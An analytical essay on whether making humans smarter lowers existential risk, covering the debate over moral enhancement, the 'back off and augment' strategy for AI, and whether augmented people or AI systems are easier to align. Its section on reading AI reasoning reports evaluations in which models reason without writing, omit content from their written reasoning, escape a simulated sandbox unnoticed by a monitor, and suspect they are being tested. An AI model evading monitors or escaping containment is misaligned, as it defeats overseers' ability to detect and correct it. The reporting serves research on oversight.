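Benson-Tilsen's more substantial argument is that good outcomes usually require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deeply, and how to care for the patient afterwards. It is easier to make a pile of nuclear fuel melt down than to draw power from it safely. If ideas are what people lack, extra intelligence should help those who want good outcomes more than those who want to cause harm.

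He also thinks that many important tasks allow only one or a few attempts. The United States, for example, has one government and cannot try a hundred constitutions for a century each to see which works best. People facing such a task have to work out the answer beforehand, which takes more thought than trial and error. By contrast, someone who only wants to do damage can usually fail, learn from it and try again.

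The normal curve gives this argument some support. Suppose that building a certain weapon takes an IQ of 130 and inventing a defence against it takes 160. If everyone gained 30 points, the number of people able to build the weapon would rise 22-fold, and the number able to invent the defence about 700-fold. The ratio of potential defenders to potential builders would therefore rise about 32-fold. But the ratio would not change if both tasks took the same ability, and it would fall if the defence were the easier task.

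The argument also assumes that the main thing people lack is ideas. That is plausible for curing cancer, but less so for much of the work of preventing catastrophes. Governments already know how to stockpile masks and lock up plutonium, and they neglect these things mainly because of money and politics. Benson-Tilsen himself lists tasks that depend less on new ideas. Campaigners who want to restrict a dangerous technology have to explain the danger to many people, who then need time to come to terms with it. Officials may be busy with other problems, and companies may lobby against the campaigners.

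### The case for improving morality first

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu also think that harm is easier than help, but they draw a gloomier conclusion. In a 2008 paper they argued that cognitive enhancement would speed up science, which is making it possible for smaller and smaller groups to kill millions. Even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to do so, a population of billions would include some. They concluded that faster progress is bad in at least one respect until people become morally better. They thought traditional moral education was probably too slow, and that safe and effective biological methods of moral improvement should be compulsory if anyone developed them.

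Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, trace the problem to evolution. For most of history, people lived in small groups with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings, and human morality is adapted to those conditions. To show that causing harm is easier than preventing it, Persson and Savulescu point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save that many lives in a day. They also compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card.

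In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) replies with cases of rapid rescue. In December 2009, a passenger named Jasper Schuringa tackled a man who was trying to set off a bomb on an airliner carrying 290 people. Vaccines can save far more people. Smallpox killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century, and its eradication has prevented further deaths every year since.

Persson and Savulescu answer that the final campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas colonists spread the disease simply by handing out infected blankets. A smallpox vaccine also does nothing against Ebola, so an attacker can choose a disease for which there is no defence. They are right that attackers have the advantage of surprise, but a good defence can keep working indefinitely, as Harris argues, and the comparison with a driver leaves that out.

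Harris also objects that many disasters, such as the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, come from incompetence rather than malice. He quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its "global village idiots", and that one could be too many. Better morals would not make such people more competent, but cognitive enhancement might. Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence is dangerous. They argue only that moral improvement is necessary, not that it would be enough.

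The most serious practical objection is that delaying cognitive enhancement would do harm. Harris points out that people would go on dying from diseases that faster science might have cured, and that humanity would be slower to learn how to deflect an asteroid. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, adds that faster science could make it possible to improve people morally. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, similarly argue that holding back cognitive enhancement would threaten the development of moral enhancement.

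Persson and Savulescu largely accept this. They write that it would be incoherent to halt the research that moral enhancement depends on. They deny having claimed that scientific progress is bad overall, but their critics had some reason to read their 2008 paper that way, since it called the growth of knowledge "instrumentally bad for us on the whole". They are left with the more modest proposal that research into making people cleverer should go together with research into making them better.

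History is a limited guide to whether cleverer societies are more dangerous. In the Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, the science journalist Ronald Bailey argues that violence has fallen as knowledge has grown. England had about 24 murders a year per 100,000 people in 1300 and has about 0.6 today. International conflicts fell from an average of six a year in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, while IQ scores were rising. However, most of the fall in English murders came before 1900, before most of the rise in scores. A falling murder rate is also weak evidence about the chance of a nuclear war because, as Persson and Savulescu point out, outbreaks of violence can become rarer while the worst possible outbreak becomes far more deadly.

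### Counting attackers and defenders

A general rise in ability could increase the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million wants to kill millions of people, that one in 10,000 is capable of it, and that the two traits are unrelated. Among 8 billion people, about one would have both traits. If one person in ten became capable, about 800 would have both.

If capability depended only on IQ, a gain of about 37 points for everyone would produce this change, and a gain of 30 points would produce about 340 capable attackers. But it also depends on equipment, money and helpers. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists and tried for years to make biological weapons, but never made one that worked. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it might have. The assumption that malice and ability are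 unrelated may also be too pessimistic, since violent offenders have lower IQ scores on average. But we can't infer much from that average about the rare person who plans a mass killing.

A general rise in ability would produce more defenders too. In the example, the number of capable people who are not malign grows from about 800,000 to about 800 million, so there are still about a million for each attacker. But keeping the same ratio does not guarantee the same level of safety. If each capable attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding in any year, the yearly risk of a successful attack is 0.1 percent with one attacker and 55 percent with 800. To bring the risk back to 0.1 percent, the defenders would have to reduce each attacker's chance to about 1 in 800,000.

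Whether a smarter population could protect itself better from attackers depends on the kind of defence. If police have to watch every suspect separately, 800 times as many defenders can only keep up with 800 times as many attackers. Other defences work against many attackers at once. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply the sequences of dangerous viruses, and a vaccine protects people whoever released the disease. Extra intelligence would help most with these defences, because one brilliant idea could reduce every attacker's chances. The danger would be greatest if the ability to attack spread before such defences were in place.

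### Risks that grow with time and risks that come with inventions

Faster progress affects different dangers in different ways. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains a distinction that Bostrom appears to have introduced in *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from remaining in a certain situation and grows the longer the situation lasts. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth over a century than over a decade. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, such as introducing a new technology, and does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

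Suppose humanity faces a state risk of 0.1 percent a year until it has developed the technology to protect itself. Britain's Stern Review of the economics of climate change used this figure for the yearly risk of extinction. If developing the technology takes 300 years, the total risk is about 26 percent. If augmented people make the same progress in 100 years, the total falls to about 10 percent.

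Faster progress does not reduce the step risks in this way, because people still introduce the same technologies. In the table, ten of these technologies are dangerous, and each carries an assumed 2 percent risk of catastrophe. The table also shows the results if better foresight halves that risk or haste doubles it.

| Time taken | Risk from each technology | Total state risk | Total step risk | Overall risk |
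|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 2% | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| 100 years | 2% | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| 100 years | 1% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 100 years | 4% | 10% | 34% | 40% |

In this example, haste that doubled the risk from each technology would cancel the whole benefit of finishing 200 years earlier. Haste could raise the risk this much by leaving less time to test, write rules and learn from small accidents. Augmented people's foresight would have to improve at least as much as they shortened the time available for it.

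The case for speed also depends heavily on the size of the state risk. At 0.001 percent a year, it would add up to only 0.3 percent over 300 years and 0.1 percent over 100, so hurrying would gain almost nothing. *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that he considers present state risks low compared with the step risk from AI. EA Forum likewise infers that most existential risk comes from steps, because human technology appears more dangerous than nature.

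Some inventions create a lasting state risk. The invention of nuclear weapons was a single step, but it created a risk of nuclear war that recurs every year. The attackers Persson and Savulescu fear would pose a similar danger, because a weapon that any small group can make remains a threat until someone finds a defence. If augmented people brought forward many such inventions, humanity would live with these risks for longer, unless the same people also brought forward the defences. The order in which inventions arrive can therefore matter more than how fast they arrive.

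### Why few very able people work on the largest dangers

Augmented people would improve foresight only if some of them chose to work on it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, doubts that many would. In a comment on Benson-Tilsen's essay, he estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145 and noted that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Ten years earlier, ignorance of the risk could have explained this, but the subject is now widely known. Dai concludes that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement would do little to correct humanity's main weakness, and it could create more and harder strategic problems.

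Dai also points out how long it took anyone to write down some very obvious strategic arguments. Another participant objected to his figure of 11 million because it assumes a world average IQ of 100. Estimates by country reduced the figure to about six or seven million, but this makes little difference to his argument.

A larger problem is that Dai looks only at very able people. Testing whether strategic judgement depends on intelligence would require comparing them with everyone else. Suppose 10,000 people worldwide work on the largest dangers and half of them have IQs above 145. Only about one in 1,400 people at that level would then do such work, which is still "almost none". But the figure for everyone else would be one in 1.6 million, so very able people would be more than a thousand times as likely to do it. Dai's observation is therefore compatible with a strong link between intelligence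 and strategic judgement.

Intelligence alone may not be enough to make people handle dangerous technology well. A very able person may understand a danger and still prefer a well-paid job, disagree about how serious the danger is, or expect others to deal with it. Benson-Tilsen accepts that society rarely rewards work whose benefits are distant and go to everyone. He compares such work to a stag hunt, a game in which several hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who doubts that the others will cooperate will hunt a hare instead, and being smarter does not change that choice if the doubt is justified.

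If there were more augmented people, more would probably work on the largest dangers, but also on everything else, including dangerous inventions. If the proportions stayed the same, a smarter population would be safer only if safety work benefited more from the additional people than work on dangerous inventions did.

Benson-Tilsen called Dai's point a good question and said he was still thinking it through. He guessed that he would continue to consider enhancement highly valuable. He would also place a high value on influencing other traits, through good parenting or perhaps through genes, though he regards the genetic route as fraught. He would want augmented children to grow up among people who reason well together and act on their conclusions. In saying this, he concedes part of Dai's argument, because the benefits of enhancement would then depend on things that enhancement does not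 provide.

### Whether wisdom can be measured or raised

Benson-Tilsen illustrates the danger of uneven improvement with a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The result would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control, in which case there would be little harm. Raising IQ without raising wisdom might have a similar effect on humanity.

He replies that wisdom and judgement are themselves difficult mental tasks, and that even good values depend on understanding. But an actual programme would mostly raise IQ, so his reply holds only to the extent that wisdom rises with it.

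The evidence suggests that some parts of good judgement improve with intelligence and others hardly do. From 2011 to 2015, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. The volunteers on average scored higher on intelligence tests than about 70 percent of the public, and the best forecasters scored higher than about 80 percent. Intelligence evidently helped, but the best forecasters were far from geniuses. By contrast, Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that students' tendency to favour evidence for their own side was almost unrelated to their mental ability, and high intelligence may simply make a person with this bias better at defending a mistake.

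The tournaments also show that people can measure and teach one kind of judgement. About an hour of training made forecasts roughly 10 percent more accurate. But the questions had clear answers, most of which arrived within about a year. Nobody can score a person's judgement about events that happen once in a thousand years, or about which goals are worth having.

Selecting embryos for wisdom would require a reliable way to measure it. One participant in the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's essay imagined a "WQ test" for wisdom and noted that nobody has one. The participant also suspected that wisdom is easier to teach than other forms of intelligence but harder to raise with drugs or genes.

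Persson and Savulescu would try to improve morality more directly. They regard altruism and a sense of justice as the central moral dispositions, and cite twin studies as evidence that both have a biological basis. They doubt that clearer thinking is enough, because people often know what is right and still do not do it. For example, someone can know that racism rests on false beliefs and still feel hostile to strangers. Harris replies that education, laws and public disapproval have greatly reduced racism without biological treatment. He adds that a drug that weakens harmful feelings might also weaken useful ones, such as anger at someone who has tortured a friend.

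There is also no agreement on what counts as a moral improvement. Some drugs appear to make people more trusting or cooperative. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow objects that calling this moral enhancement assumes a disputed account of morality, and implies that alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana can make people more moral too. A more trusting population might also be easier to deceive. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, reports Adam Carter and Emma Gordon's view that moral and cognitive enhancement are too closely connected to treat as separate kinds.

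Even a treatment that worked perfectly would help only if malign people took it. In the earlier example, 8,000 people are malign and 800 of them are capable. If nine people in ten took the treatment and malign people were as willing as anyone else, 80 capable attackers would remain. But the people who most want to cause harm would be among the least likely to volunteer, so the real number could stay close to 800. Governments could reach more of them by making the treatment compulsory, but they would then have to decide which motives citizens are free to have, and Harris would rather accept some danger than give up that freedom.

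## Whether to enhance people before building superhuman AI

Some advocates of enhancement value it mainly because they think people today aren't capable enough to build superhuman AI safely. Yudkowsky has summed up their advice as "back off and augment". Under this plan, governments would first stop anyone from building AI more capable than people. Researchers would then find ways to make people smarter, and the smarter people would work on alignment, the problem of making a powerful agent's aims compatible with the interests of those it affects.

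### The case for waiting

Yudkowsky once held nearly the opposite view. He co-founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He later decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. Two decades later, MIRI (2024) thought researchers very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and gave priority to an international halt. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares want humanity to enhance its own abilities before it attempts alignment, according to a footnote in the same strategy update. A comment on the update quotes Yudkowsky as doubting that present civilisation would succeed even "with 30-50 years of hard work".

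The fullest statement of the proposal is *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare today's AI researchers to alchemists, who often wrongly believed they had learned to turn lead into gold. In most fields, failed experiments eventually correct such mistakes. But a mistake about superhuman AI could kill everyone, so Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers who are nearly always right when they feel sure. They think people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when those ideas would fail.

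Einstein is their example of a scientist who found the right answer from very little evidence. He worked out general relativity decades before satellite clocks confirmed it. But he also spent about thirty years on a unified field theory that never succeeded, so his genius did not keep him from pursuing a wrong idea. Cognitive ability is also only weakly linked to bias towards one's own side. Higher IQ would probably help people generate ideas about alignment, but there is less evidence that it would help them give up bad ones.

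A commenter on MIRI's update disputes that alignment is beyond present ability, guessing that only ten to twenty people have tried original approaches and that many of them share the same assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists similarly spent decades searching for the ether, a substance they thought light needed to travel through. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but did not take the last step, because they were committed to older notions of space and time. Both men were brilliant, so different assumptions might have helped them more than greater intelligence.

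Yudkowsky and Soares call human enhancement the most promising of several options, but say they are very uncertain whether it would work. They are much more confident about halting the development of superhuman AI, and they invite people who dislike enhancement to support the halt anyway. They do not think augmented researchers could win a race against AI companies, and they want those researchers to have years or decades to work on alignment.

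Preparing for a halt could take years. MIRI's *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2026) therefore recommends starting now on an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous projects and verify that nobody is secretly running others. Governments could build it before agreeing on whether to use it. Soares sees enhancement as a good use of the time a halt would provide, partly because officials would find it hard to judge when AI research had become safe again but easier to recognise success in enhancement.

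A long halt to building superhuman AI would delay any cures it might bring. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "now or never" is a false choice, because medical research can continue with narrower AI. They also suggest preserving the brains of people who die in the meantime, though nobody has revived a preserved brain.

The strength of this reply depends on how likely superhuman AI is to kill everyone. About 60 million people die each year. If superhuman AI could prevent half of those deaths, a 40-year delay would lead to about 1.2 billion deaths that it could have prevented. A 15 percent chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to about the same number of expected deaths. Anyone who thinks the risk is much higher than 15 percent should therefore favour the delay even without counting future generations, but someone who puts it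 at 1 percent and counts only people alive now should not.

### Red and Blue research

If enhancement were open to everyone, augmented people would choose their own work, and many might choose to build AI. Benson-Tilsen, who now works on enhancement, takes this danger seriously. The second part of his essay on existential risk collects reasons why enhancement might increase that risk. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he previously spent seven years on AI alignment at MIRI and concluded that he was not smart enough to solve it, and that probably nobody else was either.

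Benson-Tilsen divides AI capability research into two kinds, Red and Blue, which he describes as the ends of a rough spectrum.

| | Red research | Blue research |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Very large training runs that scale up proven ideas | Open-ended searches for new ideas |
| What it needs most | Money, chips and electricity | Difficult ideas |
| How easily governments can find it | Fairly easily, because data centres use so much power | With difficulty, because ordinary computers and conversation are enough |
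| Main danger | Most likely to set off runaway self-improvement at any given time | Brings AGI closer in the long run |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Benson-Tilsen expects brilliant people to speed up Blue research the most, because it lacks hard ideas. Blue research may also attract them, since it offers technical puzzles that a person can work on alone. Many small Blue groups now work separately, so they could gain further by learning to combine their results.

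This would cause trouble for a halt that relied on counting chips. Suppose a treaty limited every data centre to a ten-thousandth of the computing power that AGI would need with today's methods. If new ideas halved the requirement every year, a permitted data centre could run AGI after about 13 years. If augmented researchers doubled that pace, it would take less than seven. Governments would have to keep tightening the limit or discourage the research itself. Social disapproval might slow Blue research somewhat, since it offers less money than Red research.

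Red research would gain less from new ideas but could still attract many augmented people. AI companies pay well, have high status, and can recruit more deliberately than scattered academics can. Benson-Tilsen also worries that these companies might hurry to finish before augmented people could replace them or restrict their work. Governments might hurry too if a rival country had enhancement and would not share it.

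### Why alignment might gain less

Capability researchers can test an idea by building a system. They can also combine a new training method with many existing designs, so one success leads to others. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment researchers lack both advantages, because the most important problems may appear only in AI more capable than any that exists, and progress often means learning why a whole class of solutions must fail.

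He compares this to the P versus NP problem in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. Researchers have proved that several broad styles of argument cannot settle it, and anyone who doesn't know those results is likely to waste time on a hopeless approach. If alignment is similar, newcomers have to learn about a long series of obstacles before they can contribute, and many people working at once would often repeat one another's efforts.

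Alignment may also need patience, humility and good judgement more than capability research does, and raising IQ would not necessarily improve these. Benson-Tilsen infers that alignment would benefit mainly from extremely able people, while capability research would also benefit from people only somewhat more able than today's researchers.

Clinics will probably be able to offer small gains in intelligence long before large ones, which would make this problem worse. For some years, there would be more people who could speed up AI capability research, but few of the exceptional people most needed for alignment research.

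Speeding up alignment and capability research equally would not help alignment finish first. Suppose that, at today's pace, AGI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 60 years away. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, AGI would arrive after 10 years and the solution after 30, so people would lose ten years before AGI without getting the solution in time. To finish first, alignment research would have to speed up more than three times as much as capability research. An effective halt would remove this condition, because only the speed of alignment research would then matter. This is the main reason Yudkowsky and Soares put the halt first.

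### Why augmented people might hold back

Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to weaken the motive for building AGI. AI companies justify their work by promising cures, cheap energy and faster science. If millions of brilliant people were already providing these things, the public would have less reason to accept the risk from AGI.

However, companies also build AI because they can copy and sell it, and enhancing people would not remove that motive. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen concedes that the effect is probably not very large, since many people who work on AI presumably want money, power or status. He still thinks a credible alternative might influence the public's hopes for the future, which are hard to measure.

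Benson-Tilsen's second argument is that abler researchers would understand the danger better. Someone who intuitively grasps exponential growth fears a pandemic after the first thousand cases, while others wait until the hospitals are full. A person who understands how viruses spread will recoil from a used needle, though the virus is invisible. He thinks a very able AI researcher might react to AGI in the same way. He accepts that clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks this is harder when a danger feels close and concrete.

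The behaviour of AI companies' leaders is evidence against this. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but they went on building more capable systems. Some may have thought the risk small enough to accept, and others may have expected less careful rivals to take their place. Greater intelligence would make people more likely to stop only if the risk really were as high as Benson-Tilsen believes and smarter people could demonstrate this to one another.

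Such a demonstration could affect even people it did not convince. AI researchers can now dismiss critics who know less about the technology, but that would be harder if most critics were clearly more capable and better informed. Benson-Tilsen expects the critics' disapproval to damage researchers' morale and make it harder for them to work together, even if AI companies recruited some augmented people. But the first large group of augmented people might know one another well and make the same mistakes. If they wrongly agreed that AGI was safe, the public would probably find them unusually persuasive.

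More speculatively, Benson-Tilsen suspects that bullying and unsuitable schools lead some very able children to distrust society and prefer ambitious projects they can pursue alone, including AI. With more peers of similar ability, they might work with others instead. He has no good estimate of how common this is and says it could describe 4 percent of such people or 40 percent.

No one knows how large any of these effects would be. Unless AI development is halted, the arguments that enhancement would speed it up seem stronger, because they rely on motives that already draw able people into the field. The opposing arguments hold only if augmented people agree about the danger and influence everyone else.

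### Millidge's comparison with AI

The proposal also assumes that augmented people would be easier to trust than AI. Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned", because the cleverest people share everyone else's basic social motives. To address the worry that augmented people might seize power, they propose starting with people who are visibly altruistic, raising their intelligence slowly and employing them in a well-designed institution.

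Choosing altruistic people to enhance would suit a method that worked on adults, but nobody can tell in advance which embryos will grow up to be altruistic. An institution could later recruit the kindest adults from a large augmented population, but the others would be free to work elsewhere.

Millidge thinks augmented people would be harder to align than AI, because their makers would have so much less control over them.

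| Task | With an AI system | With an augmented person |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a harmful change | Go back to a saved version | Impossible |
| Test behaviour | Run many copies in simulations | Observe one life in the real world |
| Control the upbringing | Choose the training data | Influence part of what a child learns |
| Correct a bad motive | Adjust the system's internal settings | Persuade, reward or punish |
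| Reproduce a good character | Copy it exactly | Impossible, since even clones differ |
| Read thoughts | Read written reasoning and decode internal signals | Use crude brain scans that the person notices |

Experiments on people would also be slow. A laboratory can train a new AI system and study the result within months, but would have to wait about twenty years to learn what kind of adult an edited embryo became. Millidge emphasises that we already know people can be selfish, that power often corrupts them, and that psychopaths can plan elaborate betrayals. Children sometimes learn the opposite of what adults teach because they see that the lesson serves the adults' interests.

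He asks what society would do if one augmented person in ten turned out to be a highly capable psychopath. Developers can switch off or retrain a dangerous AI system, and few people object, but imprisoning or forcibly re-educating people for their motives would be monstrous.

Control is only useful if developers notice that something is wrong, and Millidge admits that an AI system that appears to have lost a bad motive may only have learned to hide it during testing. Copying a system also copies any flaw its developers missed, so if a company deploys a million copies, all of them have that flaw. A million people have different faults, and some of them will usually object to what the others are doing.

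### Reading an AI system's reasoning

An important part of Millidge's case is the ability to inspect an AI system's thoughts, but that ability has become less secure. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, and a second system can check the text for signs of deception. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, examined how well this works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

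One reason is that models can now solve harder problems without writing anything down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model that AISI had tested before managed only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

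AISI also told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

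Millidge also thought developers could test an AI system without it knowing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) casts doubt on this as well. In 96 percent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A system that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

Millidge argued that if AI systems stopped reasoning in readable text, researchers could decode their internal signals instead. AISI says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. AI systems are still easier to inspect than augmented people, because nobody can read a person's private reasoning. But this advantage is smaller than it was when Millidge wrote, and it is shrinking in the most capable models, where developers need it most.

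### kh's reply

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge by the LessWrong author kh, argues that similarity matters more than control. If values depend fairly smoothly on how a mind works and grows up, then somewhat modified people in somewhat modified societies should have values close to ours. kh compares human values to a target drawn around arrows that have already landed, so the safest way to hit it again is to shoot similar arrows in a similar way.

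Each step in augmenting people would take years, so people and governments could think about it before the next one, whereas an AI system could improve much faster than a parliament can debate. Power would also be harder to concentrate. One company can own the most capable AI system and all its copies, but augmented people would belong to different families and countries. Short chains of relatives and friends who care about one another would link most people to most others.

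Millidge doubts that similar brains guarantee similar values. People in most past societies had brains like ours, but they accepted practices, such as slavery, that most people now condemn. He thinks people acquire their moral ideals largely through culture and language, which AI systems can learn from text. Language models already understand contemporary morality well and can apply it to fairly new situations.

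However, a person can understand morality without caring about it. Millidge's own example of the psychopath shows this, since psychopaths can learn their society's rules from the same books and conversations as everyone else. A language model's good answers about ethics are therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it could ignore people's wishes. We know more about what motivates people, because humans have lived with one another for thousands of years.

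One commenter on kh's essay would accept 1 percent of augmented people being psychopaths, because the other 99 percent could restrain them. Psychopaths would also have a reason to help solve alignment, since they would want to survive. Millidge writes as if every augmented person must be trustworthy, but human societies have never met that standard. They get by with a majority decent enough to enforce rules, as long as a small group of offenders cannot destroy everything.

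Much of this disagreement depends on how large the gains in intelligence are and how quickly they come. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, observed that many enthusiasts consider intelligence amplification the safe and comforting path. He did not expect it to be especially safe if it were extreme and abrupt, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but he allowed that it could be gradual. After gains of 30 or 50 IQ points over several decades, parents, courts and voters would still be dealing with a familiar kind of person, and kh's case is the better one. That case is much less secure for people with IQs that no human has ever had, since nobody knows whether values still change smoothly so far beyond the human range.

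Millidge acknowledges that waiting would give society more time to prepare for augmented people. But he argues that if neuroscientists learned enough about the brain to inspect and correct augmented people, they might also learn enough to copy its methods in software, and so build AGI by another route.

### Decades of biology against a few years of AI

Timing is the proposal's greatest weakness, because embryo methods would take years to develop and the children would then have to grow up. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). His fellow founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*).

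Leaders of AI companies have reasons to sound optimistic, but recent experience gives little reason to expect a long delay. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Experts, the public and people with excellent forecasting records had all expected slower progress than occurred. The companies' leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months generally took between six and 18. If the same correction applied to Hassabis's forecast, AGI would arrive within nine years, while a child born today was still at primary school.

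These forecasts do not all describe the same event. Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of mental work expected of an ordinary person. Benson-Tilsen is forecasting a system that could improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation. Several years could separate the two systems, though the first might do much of the work needed to build the second.

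In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen accepts that embryo methods are "almost totally useless" if his kind of AGI comes within 15 years, but he doubts that anyone should be confident it will. He thinks present systems get most of their abilities by imitating what people have written, and are still worse than people at learning from few examples. A commenter in the *FAQ*'s discussion replies that systems can also learn by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, and so acquire skills that no human demonstrated. The Jacobian counterexample supports the commenter, because the AI model that found it had no human solution to imitate. AGI may still need an idea that nobody has had, but that possibility is now a weaker basis for a plan.

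Benson-Tilsen also argues that enhancement is worth pursuing even if AGI will probably come first. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone builds AGI, and that augmented people would make the world safe after 50 years. Shortening that to 40 years would lower the total risk by about 5 percentage points. At 10 percent a year, the reduction would still be about 1 point. These figures assume augmented people would certainly succeed. If they had one chance in five, the reductions would be about 1 point and 0.2 points, respectively.

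The table shows how likely it is that no one will have built AGI by the time augmented people could start work. A strong method for adults would be ready in 2041 if it took 15 years to develop. Children born in 2035 would be 25 in 2060, and those born in 2045 would be 25 in 2070. The 2060 date is close to Benson-Tilsen's best case, because he thinks $200 million to $1 billion might make strong embryo methods technically possible within five or ten years.

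| Yearly chance of AGI | No AGI by 2041 | No AGI by 2060 | No AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93% | 84% | 80% |
| 2% | 74% | 50% | 41% |
| 5% | 46% | 17% | 10% |
| 10% | 21% | 3% | 1% |

A halt would have to be very reliable to give the plan a good chance. For a 90 percent chance of reaching 2070 without AGI, it would have to keep the chance of AGI being built each year below about 1 in 400. The researchers would still need years or decades after that to solve alignment.

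The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an imperfect but useful comparison. It came into force in 1970, and over the next 44 years India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons for the first time. That is a good record by most standards, but if Yudkowsky is right about AI, a single failure of this kind would be enough to kill everyone.

Even an ambitious plan for delay allows much less time. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his team, in which the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent runaway self-improvement. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of alignment work, when enhanced children born in 2035 would be five years old.

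Some critics expect biological enhancement to take even longer than the table assumes. One participant in the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's essay would want a lightly modified generation to reach adulthood in good health before doctors attempted larger changes, and guesses that gains of 20 or 30 points are about 50 years away. A critic in the discussion of *New cause area*, another of Benson-Tilsen's essays, argues that making people smarter in the hope that they later solve alignment is a very indirect strategy, and would rather fund alignment directly.

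Benson-Tilsen replies that enhancement has so few researchers that one more could make a large difference. He also argues that a halt, like bailing out a leaking boat, only postpones disaster unless someone fixes the underlying problem. If enhancement is the only lasting solution, making it available a year earlier is worth as much as extending the halt by a year. This is a good argument for starting the research before a halt, but it does not make a halt more likely.

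### Whether adults could become smarter sooner

A strong method for enhancing adults would save the twenty years or more that children need to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would switch to such methods if he thought they could work within a couple of decades, and would probably join a project to develop them on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without a project that large, he doubts that adult methods would be faster.

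Part of the problem is a lack of data. Geneticists can learn which variants affect intelligence by studying living people, but nobody has a comparable record of attempts to enhance adult brains. A researcher who tried a new treatment might wait a year for one result. Animal experiments could show whether the treatment was safe, but not whether it would make a person better at mathematics or philosophy. Even a treatment that worked might take years to show its full effect, because the person would have to develop new ways of thinking.

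Adult brains are also hard to reach, because the skull and the blood-brain barrier impede the delivery of drugs and cells. The market for enhancing adults is smaller than the market for embryo screening, which many parents want for health reasons. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects a long series of slow experiments, which could itself take decades.

MIRI's strategy update mentions another route, whole-brain emulation, in which scientists would copy a person's brain into software. An emulated researcher could run faster than a living one and would not need to grow up. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation would be extremely difficult and very dangerous, and would take longer than embryo methods. Emulation would also lose much of what reassures kh about augmented people, because anyone with enough computers could copy and speed up an emulated person.

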